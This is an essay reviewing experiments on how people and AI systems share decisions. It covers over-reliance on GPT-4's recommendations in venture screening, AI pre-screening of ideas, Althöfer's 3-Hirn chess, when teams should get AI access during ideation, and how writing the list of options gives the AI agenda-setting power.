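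Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice.

Both pairs had plenty of room to improve on either member's accuracy. If the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them is right about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. To reach those rates, the pair only has to choose the answer of whichever one is right when they disagree.

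With the hotel reviews, the person and the AI would disagree 48% of the time, and the AI would be right in 69% of those cases. A person who always deferred to the AI would match its score of 73%, and to beat it they would have to choose the right side in more than 69% of disagreements. The pair's actual score implies that people chose the right side only about 60% of the time, so they lost more correct answers by overruling the AI than they gained. With the birds, the pair came close to the maximum.

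Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI's answer. They did not test this directly, but if they are right, a reviewer who improves an AI's choices today could make them worse after the next upgrade. On Kickstarter, for example, averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a worse ranking than the model's own. A company that gained from letting its managers overrule its AI in 2024 should check whether it still gains.

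### Reasons that raise agreement

People who struggle to tell when an AI is right might do better if it explains itself. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested this with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. MIT Solve's staff normally screen out about half of all entries before outside judges see the rest.

The experiment used 48 entries, drawn at random from the 531 in a 2024 competition on fair access to health care. There were 228 evaluators: 156 students and recent graduates, and 72 people connected with MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts. They made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject an entry, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes for each. Every evaluator worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons from GPT-4.

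MIT Solve uses five criteria. Three are largely factual: whether the venture has at least a prototype, whether it addresses the competition's question and whether it relies on technology. The other two require evaluators to judge whether the entry is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside judge's time.

| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
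|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with GPT-4 | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when GPT-4 passed the entry | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when GPT-4 rejected the entry | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

GPT-4 passed only 42% of the entries, so evaluators who followed it became stricter. The recommendation alone caused most of the change. Reasons strengthened the effect mainly when GPT-4 had rejected an entry on a matter of judgement. Without AI, evaluators passed 76% of those entries. A recommendation alone lowered that figure by 20 percentage points, and a recommendation with reasons lowered it by 32. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on factual grounds, adding reasons made no detectable difference.

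GPT-4 could change more decisions by recommending rejection, because evaluators already passed most of the entries that it passed. Interviews with MIT Solve's staff suggest that its rejections also had more influence because evaluators tended to give an entry the benefit of the doubt when they had no clear reason to reject it, and GPT-4 gave them one. Evaluators had no way to check a claim that a venture was not good enough as they could check a claim that it had no prototype, by looking at the entry. GPT-4's reasons swayed experts about as much as they swayed everyone else.

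GPT-4 also produced its reasons by predicting words, just as it produced its verdict. The reasons were therefore not a record of how it had reached the verdict, and it could write a fluent case for rejecting a good entry.

### Did the evaluators choose better?

Lane and colleagues compared the quality of the choices using scores from outside judges. Evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendation selected better entries than those who worked without AI or those who also saw its reasons.

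Later versions of the paper differ on the second point. De Freitas and colleagues describe a 2026 version in which people given recommendations without reasons again did better than people working alone, while people given recommendations with reasons did not. But *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers the same experiment, reports that people did better with either kind of help than with none. It is therefore unclear whether reasons cancel the benefit of a recommendation. The experiment had only 48 entries, so a few of them could change the result.

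The 2026 version gives the clearest evidence of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's recommendation when one's own judgement would have been right. Evaluators who saw reasons for GPT-4's recommendations looked less closely at the entries and overruled it less often, even when overruling it would have improved the decision. The effect was strongest for borderline entries, where a second opinion should be most useful. The experiment compared evaluators with and without help, so it tests augmentation rather than synergy.

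De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companies should withhold an AI's reasons during screening. That seems right for matters of judgement, but the case is weaker for factual criteria. In the first version of the study, evaluators who clicked around an entry more were more likely to overrule the AI when it rejected the entry on factual grounds, most clearly if they had seen its reasons. An evaluator who reads a short note that an entry mentions no prototype may look for one.

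Research on other tasks suggests the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* quotes Helena Vasconcelos, who argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. If checking the reasons takes as long as reading the entry, they accept the AI's answer. An explanation can also prompt people to overrule an AI without improving their decisions. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports an experiment in which people overruled an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations drew attention to gender. They suspected bias, but their decisions were no more accurate than other participants'.

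In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), however, explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of who would default. The explanations complemented what participants privately knew, yet participants undervalued them. An explanation may therefore help a manager who knows something the AI doesn't, by showing what the AI has already taken into account. MIT Solve's evaluators had little such private knowledge, since everything they knew about a venture was in its entry.

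Working closely with AI can also affect a choice even when the AI makes no recommendation. Kozminski University's *When working closely with AI backfires* describes an experiment in which people generated ideas with an AI agent, picked the best one and wrote a plan for it. Close collaboration made their selection worse. AI users at Procter & Gamble similarly seem to have picked their best idea less often. The researchers suggest that close collaboration breaks up the thinking a good decision needs.

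### Letting AI discard the weakest options

A company can avoid some of these problems by giving the AI and the person different parts of the selection. In one two-stage design, the AI discards the weakest options and experts choose from the rest without any recommendation.

Bell, Pescher and colleagues (2026) describe a screen of this kind in *Smarter Idea Selection*. They developed it on 21 company contests with 4,191 ideas, and counted an idea as good if the contest's experts had shortlisted it. Their screening curve plots the share of good ideas lost against the share of all ideas removed. Removing ideas at random would produce a straight diagonal, because good and bad ideas would be lost at the same rate. A useful screen's curve stays well below that diagonal.

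At its best setting, their model removed 44% of the ideas and lost 14% of the good ones. In traditional contests, managers tend to accept losing up to 15% of good ideas to remove a quarter of the pool, or 30% to remove half. By that standard, they would accept losing about 26% to remove 44%. For companies that can't risk losing a winner, a two-step version removed 21% of the ideas without losing any contest's first-place idea.

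Suppose a contest draws 3,000 ideas, of which experts would consider 60 good. The model would remove 1,320 ideas, including about eight of the good ones, and save 110 hours of reading at five minutes per idea. Losing those eight would matter little to a company that needs ten decent improvements to an existing product, but one of them might be the best idea in the contest.

The original paper, *Can AI Help in Ideation?*, reports that even the best earlier models could not match experts at choosing the best ideas, but a simple statistical model could remove those that experts considered bad. The selection formula helps to explain why a judge too weak to make the final choice can still make a useful first cut. With 100 unrelated ideas, a judge with an accuracy of 0.3 gives the top score to the best idea only about 5% of the time. If the judge only has to remove the lowest-scoring 44%, the best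 idea remains about 83% of the time.

The most useful signal in the model was "word atypicality", which measures how far an idea's vocabulary departs from that of the other ideas in the contest. Vague and off-topic entries tend to score high, but an original idea may too. A shoe with a folding heel, for example, would stand out among desk lamps. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some unusual ideas start new product categories, and advise screening out fewer ideas in new markets. Their 14% figure doesn't fully measure the risk of losing such ideas, because it counts only good ideas that experts had recognised.

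Language models have so far added little to this kind of screen. Yang, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, analysed the 153 contests in which better use of past ratings cut the reading by 28.4%. They attribute 3.8% of that reduction to the language model, which is about one percentage point, or nearly four if the 3.8% refers to all the reading.

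The language model had a larger effect on how many experts the platform needed. Statistical methods alone made three of ten experts redundant, and adding the language model raised this to five. The experts whose ratings the model could reproduce were not necessarily the worst. A platform that dropped them could still imitate their judgement, but without new ratings from them, it could not check whether the imitation was still accurate.

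All these results are savings in effort. They lead to better choices only if the experts use the saved time to read the remaining ideas more carefully.

### Letting AI set the limits of the choice

In the MIT Solve experiment, evaluators could ignore the AI entirely or follow it without thinking. The AI system in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) prevents both in most cases, because it removes the options it rates as poor and the person has to pick from the rest.

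They tested this on a game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and at each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile while fire may spread from the others. The AI, a small program trained on the game, scores every move from 0 to 1. The system adds a small random boost to the lower scores, then offers the player all the moves that score within a set margin of the best one. Players can choose any burning tile when the margin is 1, but when it is 0 they are nearly always offered only the AI's top-scoring move.

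The researchers recruited 1,600 people to play ten games each, with margins ranging from 0 to 1. Players who could choose freely did much worse than the AI. The best results came with a margin of about 0.1, where people and the AI together did better than either alone. Reward in the game is roughly the negative of the number of tiles lost. At this margin, it was 29.65% better than when people chose freely and 2.31% better than when the AI played alone.

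The lead over the AI is small, and it is probably a little inflated because the researchers chose the best of many margins after seeing the results. But several margins beat the AI, so the lead is unlikely to be luck alone.

When the margin is narrow, the player's mistakes do little harm, because the AI rates every move on offer as nearly as good as the best one. The player can still correct the AI when it misjudges a close call. The player never has to decide how much to trust the AI, a judgment people made badly with the hotel reviews.

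A company could make a shortlist in the same way, by including every product that scores within a set margin of the top one. If the AI scores the convertible shoe at 0.9 and nothing else above 0.6, a margin of 0.1 means the manager sees only the shoe. If 15 products score between 0.8 and 0.9, the manager sees all 15. A shortlist of exactly ten would include nine weak products in the first case and leave out five good ones in the second.

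The margin is hard to set. Straitouri and colleagues had thousands of games with immediate scores, and they point out that one simple game may not represent real decisions. A company that launches two products a year can't try dozens of margins. It could tune one on frequent, quickly measured choices, such as advertising headlines, but that margin may not suit choosing products.

### Two chess programs and a coordinator

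In the 1980s, the mathematician Ingo Althöfer tried a stricter version of this idea in chess. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes a player with "three brains", as the German name means, later known as 3-Hirn. Two chess computers each proposed a move, and a human coordinator chose between them. He could never play a move of his own, so if both computers proposed the same move, he had to play it.

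Althöfer took the principle partly from architectural competitions, in which a jury chooses among designs others have drawn. Chess computers of the time rarely made immediate blunders, but they played aimlessly when a position needed a long-term plan. He hoped the computers would handle the short-term tactics and the coordinator would supply the plan.

In its first 20 games, against eight club players and with Althöfer as coordinator, 3-Hirn won seven and lost 13. The two computers were only mid-range machines, and Althöfer always chose the sharper of their two moves.

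He did much better with stronger programs. By the mid-1990s he estimated that 3-Hirn was about 200 rating points stronger than the programs playing alone, an advantage that normally earns about 76% of the points in a match. His own rating had never passed 2,000, while the best of his programs was rated above 2,400. In an earlier test, choosing between two programs' moves by coin flip scored about level with each program over 32 games, so the gain probably came from his choices and not from mixing two programs.

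The best-known result came from a variant called List-3-Hirn, in which each program lists several moves instead of one. Althöfer (1998) reports that List-3-Hirn beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess, which rearranges the pieces at the start. The match had only eight games, too few to measure List-3-Hirn's strength precisely.

Althöfer was a much weaker player than his programs, yet he improved their play. In Vaccaro and colleagues' results, by contrast, a weaker person usually made a stronger AI's decisions worse. Althöfer probably succeeded largely because the rules let him choose only moves that a strong program had recommended. He was also better than the programs at one part of the task, and he had studied how they behaved. He did badly in a 1996 tournament when he used a program whose evaluations he could not interpret.

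Chess programs then became stronger than any human player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary computer beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. Programs on mobile phones can now beat the strongest players. The 3-Hirn results come from a time when a good amateur could still see something that the programs missed, so they are not evidence that a coordinator would improve today's programs. Similarly, having a manager choose between two AI-recommended strategies helps only while the manager is better than the AI at some part of the judgement.

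### Deciding which cases to pass on

A company can let AI settle some decisions and pass the others to a person, instead of having them share every one. Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT recommend dividing tasks so that each partner does only what it does best, but just three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, these pairs beat the better partner working alone by 0.22. The margin of error runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a gain or a loss.

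Lane and colleagues propose dividing the screening of MIT Solve entries by criterion. AI would first remove entries that fail a factual test, such as having a prototype, and people would judge the quality of the rest. The AI's rejections would still need checking, because evaluators working without AI passed 41% of the entries that GPT-4 rejected on factual grounds, so either they or GPT-4 had missed something.

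Another way is to divide the cases by how sure the AI is. Suppose 200 ventures apply to a competition. The AI is sure about 120 of them and judges 95% of those correctly, but it judges only 60% of the other 80 correctly. A person is right 75% of the time in both groups. The AI alone would get 162 right, and the person alone would get 150. If the AI decides the 120 and the person decides the 80, they would get 174 right, and the person would read fewer than half the applications.

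This gain depends on the person being more accurate than the AI on the cases it passes to them. If those 80 applications are hard for everyone, and the person is also right about only 60% of them, passing them on adds 80 readings without improving accuracy. Hiding the AI's reasons in the cases it passes on would also be wise, since MIT Solve's evaluators were most easily swayed on borderline entries.

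People also need a way to tell when the AI is likely to be wrong, and a language model's stated confidence may not be a reliable guide. GPT-4 gave MIT Solve a percentage for each criterion, and the researchers set the pass mark at 75%. They call that threshold somewhat arbitrary because the percentages were not true probabilities. A company can test such figures on past cases with known results. It would group the cases by the AI's stated confidence and count how often the AI and the company's managers were right in each group. It would then automate decisions only at the confidence levels where the AI did at least as well as the managers.

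## Does it matter when AI enters the work, and who goes first?

A company that has decided who generates options and who chooses among them must also decide when to use AI. A team might consult AI before anyone has written down an idea, after everyone has, or only once a shortlist exists. Huang and colleagues argue that AI's ideas help much more if they arrive before the team compares its options than if they arrive afterwards. Other researchers have studied whether people should think before they consult AI, and how people feel about the resulting work.

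### Fifteen minutes before the screen or after it

In February and March 2026, Huang and colleagues asked 148 teams of three students at a Chinese university to design products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Teams spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes checking their proposals. The AI was DeepSeek V3.2, and only the team member who asked a question could see its answer.

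The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of five schedules. Early and late teams both had the AI for 15 minutes. They used it about equally, with 14.9 queries per early team and 13.8 per late team. In one group with early access, every answer also had a warning below it that AI's output might not be accurate. The table shows the averages for each schedule.

| When the team had AI | Creativity score | Ideas at the screen | Proposals submitted | Submitted text that dated from before the screen |
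|---|---|---|---|---|
| While searching (early) | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 | 71% |
| While searching, with a warning | 4.71 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 51% |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32% |
| While selecting (late) | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% |
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 22% |

Teams that had AI early scored 0.36 points higher than teams that had it late (g = 0.62) and 0.49 points higher than teams without AI. Late teams scored 0.13 points higher than teams without AI. That difference could be due to chance, although the margin of error allows for a gain of up to 0.46. Teams that had AI throughout did as well as early teams. In most experiments, including the one at Procter & Gamble, AI is available throughout, so the results mix the effects of early and late use.

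Teams that used AI early brought about 20 written ideas to the screening stage instead of four, then discarded most of them. Nearly all of the 20 came from the AI. The number of ideas members wrote themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3, so the AI partly replaced their own thinking.

Late teams reached the screening stage with as few ideas as teams without AI, and then largely abandoned them. Although they were told to choose among the ideas they already had, they used 29% of their queries to ask for new options, compared with 11% for teams that had AI from the start. Some of those queries were probably attempts to learn the tool, but the figures are still 21% and 9% when each team's first three queries are excluded. Late teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable gain in average quality.

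### Why a late idea escapes comparison

Huang and colleagues explain these results with a model of a team that has a fixed amount of time. The team collects ideas, keeps the best few and divides its remaining time equally among them. Working on an idea improves it, but each extra minute helps less than the one before.

Suppose the AI then offers a new idea, already written out. The team can discard it, compare it with the proposals it has, or add it without comparing. A comparison takes time away from development, and each minute is worth more as less time remains. A team that expects some credit for every proposal will therefore add a late idea without comparing it. In the paper's numerical example, where a comparison takes a tenth of the selection stage, the team compares only if about half of the stage or more remains.

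The model also predicts that teams without AI during the search will ask for more new ideas after the screen. A new idea that nobody has compared with others is likely to be of about average quality, so it is worth adding to a weak set of proposals but not to a strong one. Teams that had AI during the search have stronger sets. In the example, teams without early access request 4.8 new ideas after the screen, and teams with it request 2.1. The real teams made 4.1 and 1.2 such requests.

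The advantage of early over late access then has three parts. Let n be the number of ideas the team has on its own and x the number the AI supplies. Let k be the number of ideas the team keeps after screening and r the number of late ideas the team adds. T(n) is the expected average quality of the best k ideas out of n, and m is the average quality of all ideas.

- The screening premium is T(n + x) − T(n). It is the gain from choosing the best k ideas from a larger pool.
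- The dilution of quality is r / (k + r) × (T(n) − m). Late ideas make up r / (k + r) of the submission, and on average each is worse than a screened idea by T(n) − m.
- The dilution of development time is the quality that each proposal loses because k + r proposals share the time instead of k. Help from the AI with development can reduce this loss or even turn it into a gain.

In one version of the example, the team has six ideas and keeps two, and the AI supplies six more. An early team chooses its two from all 12, which gives it a screening premium of 0.25 points. A late team adds all six AI ideas to the two it kept, so three quarters of its submission is unscreened, and it loses 0.43 points. It loses another 0.28 because each of its eight proposals gets only a quarter of the time that each of the early team's two gets. The early team is therefore ahead by 0.96 points.

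The experiment clearly supports only the screening premium. Experts rated proposals from teams that got AI late as at least as detailed as those from teams without AI, so the AI's help with development seems to have made up for the lost time. Proposals from before the screen scored no higher than later ones, so there was no sign of diluted quality either. This fits older evidence that people choose poorly among their own ideas, since a team loses little by abandoning a shortlist it picked almost at random.

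However, the screening premium shrinks when people choose poorly. If teams screened with an accuracy of 0.3, rather than perfectly, as the researchers assumed, the larger pool would account for only about 0.14 of the 0.49 points that teams with early access to AI gained over teams without it. So either the teams chose much better than most people do, or early access also helped in some other way.

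### Other explanations for the gap

Early teams had almost 40 minutes to discuss and improve the AI's first ideas, while late teams had at most 25. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of getting the AI before the screen from the effect of getting it early in the session, because the screen came at minute 15 in every session.

The AI also had different standing instructions at each stage: to provide as many ideas as possible during the search, and to refine and evaluate ideas during selection. Late teams that wanted new ideas were therefore asking an assistant that wasn't set up to generate them. Comparing late teams with those that had AI throughout avoids this problem, because both had the same assistant and instructions during selection. That comparison shows that earlier access matters, but it doesn't explain why.

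Teams also had a reason to submit more proposals. The researchers told them that experts would judge mainly creativity and feasibility but give some weight to quantity, and members of the ten best teams won a bonus. The main result ignores quantity because it uses the average score of a team's proposals. If each proposal added only 0.1 points to that average, late teams would do detectably better than teams without AI. At 0.46 points per proposal, the early teams would lose their lead over the late teams.

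A company that wants one good product cares most about a team's best proposal, and late access looks better on that measure. Late teams' best proposals scored 0.43 points higher than those of teams without AI. Early teams' best proposals scored only 0.22 points higher than late teams', a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the 0.43 is probably due to the optimizer's curse, because late teams submitted more proposals. The company would also have to screen the late teams' proposals again to find the best one.

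The experts agreed only modestly, and the average of their four ratings had a reliability of 0.44. Random disagreement doesn't bias the comparison between schedules, but it makes every estimate less precise. The gap between early and late teams is statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers had chosen in advance, but not after two stricter ones. The early teams' lead over teams without AI is significant after all three.

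These doubts don't change the practical advice much. Whether the screen or the timing explains the result, a team that can use AI at only one stage should use it while collecting ideas. Leaving it on afterwards did no harm in this experiment.

### AI judges that missed the cost of late access

Huang and colleagues also had ten language models, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, score every proposal using the experts' criteria. The next table shows how much higher each schedule's scores were than those of teams without AI, in standard deviations of the team scores.

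| When the team had AI | Human experts | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| While searching (early) | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| While selecting (late) | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Throughout | 0.77 | 1.41 |

The AI judges' scores reflected the benefit of access to AI, but did not differ between early and late access. Part of the reason is that their average score fell by only 0.06 points for each additional proposal in a submission, compared with 0.18 for the experts. Differences in the number of proposals, the share of AI text and the quality of the writing together account for about 30% of the disagreement between the experts and the AI judges over timing. Most of the rest arises because the experts rated late teams' proposals as less original and less useful, and the AI judges did not.

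A company that used AI both to produce ideas and to grade them would therefore conclude that it doesn't matter when its teams get access to it. The models' grades agreed closely, but the models may share the same errors. The experts could be wrong too, since nobody has built or sold any of these products.

### Writing down your own ideas first

If people should use AI before they screen ideas, they still have to decide whether to think for themselves before using it. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to come up with arguments for a health claim, such as "urine makes a jellyfish sting worse." Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas first.

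| | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Confidence in own creativity (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.3 |

Among people who started with AI, confidence in their own creativity fell from 5.1 to 4.6 during the task, while the others' confidence hardly changed. One participant who started with AI said it was so fast that putting in any thought seemed pointless.

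The results for the ideas themselves are weaker. The difference in the number of ideas could be due to chance. The lower overlap partly results from the design, because people can't copy an AI's ideas before seeing them. The overlap score also rises with the number of AI suggestions a person requests, so heavier use of the AI could explain some of the gap. Qin and colleagues found no clear difference in how varied each person's ideas were, and they did not measure how good the ideas were.

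Huang and colleagues point out that this experiment, which seems to favour late access, doesn't conflict with the one with student teams, which seems to favour early access, because Qin and colleagues introduced the AI before anyone screened the ideas in both conditions. A team could follow both results by writing ideas alone for a few minutes, then using AI to add more, and then choosing. Neither experiment tested this sequence, but it might also prevent the drop from 3.9 to 1.3 in the number of ideas that people contributed themselves.

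### When the designer already knows how to draw

The effect of late access may depend on what the AI does and who is using it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, asked 192 students to design a poster promoting a rural Chinese county. The 84 design students counted as experts and the rest as novices. Students had an AI image generator while sketching ideas, while producing the final poster, at both stages or at neither.

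At the sketching stage, AI raised novelty by 0.8 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, and experts gained about as much as novices. It also added four to eight minutes. The researchers call this a slight loss of efficiency, but the stage lasted only about nine minutes on average, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement.

At the final stage, AI still made novices' posters more creative. Experts who used it took 57% longer than experts who didn't, and their posters were no more creative. Screen recordings showed that they revised and redid much more. A field experiment with professional designers and a newer AI tool also found that AI helped with ideas but slowed production.

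Hou and colleagues attribute this to the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method stops an expert from using a better one. In chess studies, most expert players chose a well-known five-move checkmate and overlooked a shorter one. In Bauer College's *The Art of AI*, Hou explains that AI makes images differently from trained designers, who can find its output burdensome to revise.

Huang and colleagues cite the poster experiment as support for their account because AI helped before participants chose a design and harmed experts afterward. But novices also gained from AI after that choice, probably because it could draw and they could not. Late access to AI may therefore be worthwhile when it supplies a skill the team lacks, and less so when it only supplies more options.

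### An AI that asks and an AI that rewrites

People who go first can still lose control of their idea. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors. Most then refined their idea with a language model in one of several ways. In the "model-led" version, the model rewrote the idea. In the two "human-led" versions, the model asked questions or made suggestions, and the person rewrote the idea.

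Car industry experts rated the ideas, and both approaches improved quality. But when the model did the rewriting, the ideas became more alike and people felt less ownership of them. The human-led versions avoided both problems, and questions made the ideas more varied. A second experiment, in which 640 people developed product ideas, supported these findings.

A designer who thinks of the convertible shoe could ask a chatbot to improve the description or ask it what a buyer might object to. Either should produce a better idea, but the designer is more likely to feel that the shoe is theirs after asking about objections.

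An older experiment with poems had similar results. In 2024, McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys compared people who wrote a poem with AI and people who only edited a poem AI had written. According to *The influence of generative artificial intelligence on creative cognition of design students*, the co-writers were more confident in their own creativity (4.62 compared with 3.74), and experts rated their poems as more creative (14.70 compared with 12.53). The researchers concluded that confidence improved the poems, but seeing that their poem was good may also have made people more confident. Today's models write much better than those of 2024, so the gap in quality may have changed.

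### What a pure selector may lose

A pure selector only accepts or rejects what the AI produces. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) comes closest to testing this role. In the study, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. On the second day, one group could only confirm or reject what the AI wrote and was told not to add ideas. Another group supplied the idea and the outline and left the drafting and editing to the AI. A third worked with the AI at every step.

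The students who only confirmed did worst. Compared with students who worked with the AI throughout, the change in their stories' overall quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points worse on a seven-point scale. Their stories were also the most alike. They were less satisfied with the AI's help than the other groups and expressed less pride in their stories; one was "far from proud of" theirs. They took about as long as the other two groups.

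The quality result is weak evidence about current models, because ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the loss of satisfaction to last longer, since it seems to come from people's wish to have a say in their work. But their test was unusually strict, because people could only answer yes or no. Someone who picks the best of 20 ideas by their own standards has more say and may feel more ownership.

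People report a similar loss outside the laboratory. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg studied 651 people in the United States and Britain for *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026). Participants recalled one thing they had made alone and one they had made with AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Helped You Make It* (2026). They rated the AI-assisted work as less authentic and said they had been less motivated to do it for its own sake (4.08 versus 4.93 out of 7 in the first study). In one of the studies, agreement that the work "contains love" averaged 3.92 for AI-assisted work and 5.60 for work done alone. Participants also reported slightly more guilt and shame about AI-assisted work, but their ratings were near the bottom of the scale.

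These differences do not prove that AI caused the loss of feeling. People may use AI mainly for work they care less about, such as a routine report, and do the things they love by hand. The same problem affects the researchers' conclusion that a lack of love explains the lack of authenticity. They tried to test it by having people think about either the passionate or the routine parts of making something, but this did not change how much love people saw in their work.

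Carson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the effect can outlast the task and is larger for skilled people. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that after using AI, people lost more intrinsic motivation and became more bored than people who had worked without it. He (2026) found that experts' sense of ownership and agency fell more than novices' did. The people whose judgement a company most wants for screening options may therefore be the ones who like that role least.

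Feeling less ownership may help when screening ideas, because people with no idea of their own have less reason to push for one. It is likely to do harm later, when someone has to carry the idea out. Maier and colleagues argue that people need motivation to put an idea into practice, and a founder who picked the convertible shoe from a list may give up on it sooner than one who thought of it. However, these studies measured feelings during or after a task, or about past work, and did not follow anyone through months of developing a product.

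A selector can regain some of this ownership with little effort. The students who supplied only the idea and the outline were more satisfied than those who just confirmed, and took no longer. Before the AI generates any options, the person on a product team who will choose among them could write down the need the product should meet.

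## If AI writes the list of options, who is really deciding?

A person who picks from an AI's list has the final say, but only over what is on the list. Decades ago, researchers who study voting and organisations worked out how much power this can give whoever writes the list. Recent experiments show that AI can have some of the same power, often without the chooser noticing.

### What a proposer can get approved

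Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied public budgets that voters can only accept or reject. A school superintendent, for example, proposes a budget. If voters reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Nobody else can put a proposal on the ballot, so voters can't hold out for the budget they would like best.

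The same logic works with a single chooser. Suppose the head of a company thinks the best launch budget for the convertible shoe is $500,000, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The marketing director's ideal is $900,000, and only the director can make a proposal. If the head rejects it, the status quo of $200,000 stands. That is $300,000 below the head's ideal, so the head will accept anything up to $800,000, which is $300,000 above it. The director therefore proposes $800,000. The head was free to refuse, but ends up no better off than if nobody had proposed anything.

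Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent chooser says yes. Without that assumption, the director would propose slightly less than 8. The table shows how the result changes with the status quo.

| Status quo | Budgets the head would accept | Director's proposal | Distance from the head's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 only | none | 0 |

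The worse the status quo, the more the director can get. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, even though the best size for a new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, within a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda.

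### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

The head of the company at least knew what budget would be best. Many choosers know much less about the options than whoever proposed them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". A manager who can overrule a subordinate has formal authority, but if the manager knows too little to use it, the subordinate has real authority.

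In their model, the manager and the subordinate each try to find out what the possible projects are worth. A manager who succeeds picks the best project for the company, and one who fails approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends. This is sensible because some projects are very bad, and an uninformed manager might pick one of those.

Suppose the best project is worth $150,000 to the company, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 60% of that on average. The manager learns what the projects are worth in 20% of cases, and the subordinate does in 90%. The subordinate's recommendation decides when the subordinate is informed and the manager isn't, which happens 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and the company earns an average of $94,800. If the manager were informed half the time, the subordinate's recommendation would decide in 45% of cases and the average would rise to $115,500, before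 counting the cost of the manager's time.

Aghion and Tirole expect managers to lose real authority when they are overloaded or the decision is urgent. A manager who receives 200 ideas from an AI before a Friday deadline faces both conditions. But one of Aghion and Tirole's reasons for accepting some loss of control doesn't apply to AI. Employees put less effort into finding good projects if their manager often overrules them, but a company can check a language model's proposals as closely as it likes without reducing the model's effort.

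Recruiters are an example of the gap between the two kinds of authority. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in hiring. Most felt that they alone made the decisions, but AI often wrote the job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and summarised the interviews. One recruiter said she didn't need to double-check which candidates her AI filter had removed. Another moved candidates forward "almost blindly" once a bot had approved them, but said "I still feel I'm in control" because the bot followed her instructions.

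She has a point, since a recruiter who sets a bot's criteria has made part of the decision. That defence is weaker for recruiters who also let AI write the criteria. The interviews can't show how often AI changed who got a job, and only a small fraction of the 560 people the researchers contacted online took part.

### Can an AI steer a choice without wanting anything?

The marketing director wants a large budget. A language model can have a similar effect without wanting anything. If most of the launch plans in its training data were for big campaigns, it might suggest budgets of 7, 8 and 9. A head who picks the smallest still spends 7, and may never consider 5.

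The director raises the proposal from 8 to 9 on learning that the status quo is 0. An AI with no stake in the budget is less dangerous in this respect, because it has no reason to exploit a weak fallback. The agenda-setter model therefore fits best when somebody has given the AI a goal, such as selling sponsored products.

Unlike the voters, a user can also ask for more options, reject them all or consult a second system. Suppose asking again would certainly get the head a plan for 5, but the effort would be as unwelcome as a budget one unit from the ideal. The head would then refuse anything above 6. But people ask again only if they suspect that something better exists. In the Chinese design experiment, teams that received AI late often asked it for new options, probably because they could see that they had only a few. A list of 20 polished ideas gives people less reason to ask.

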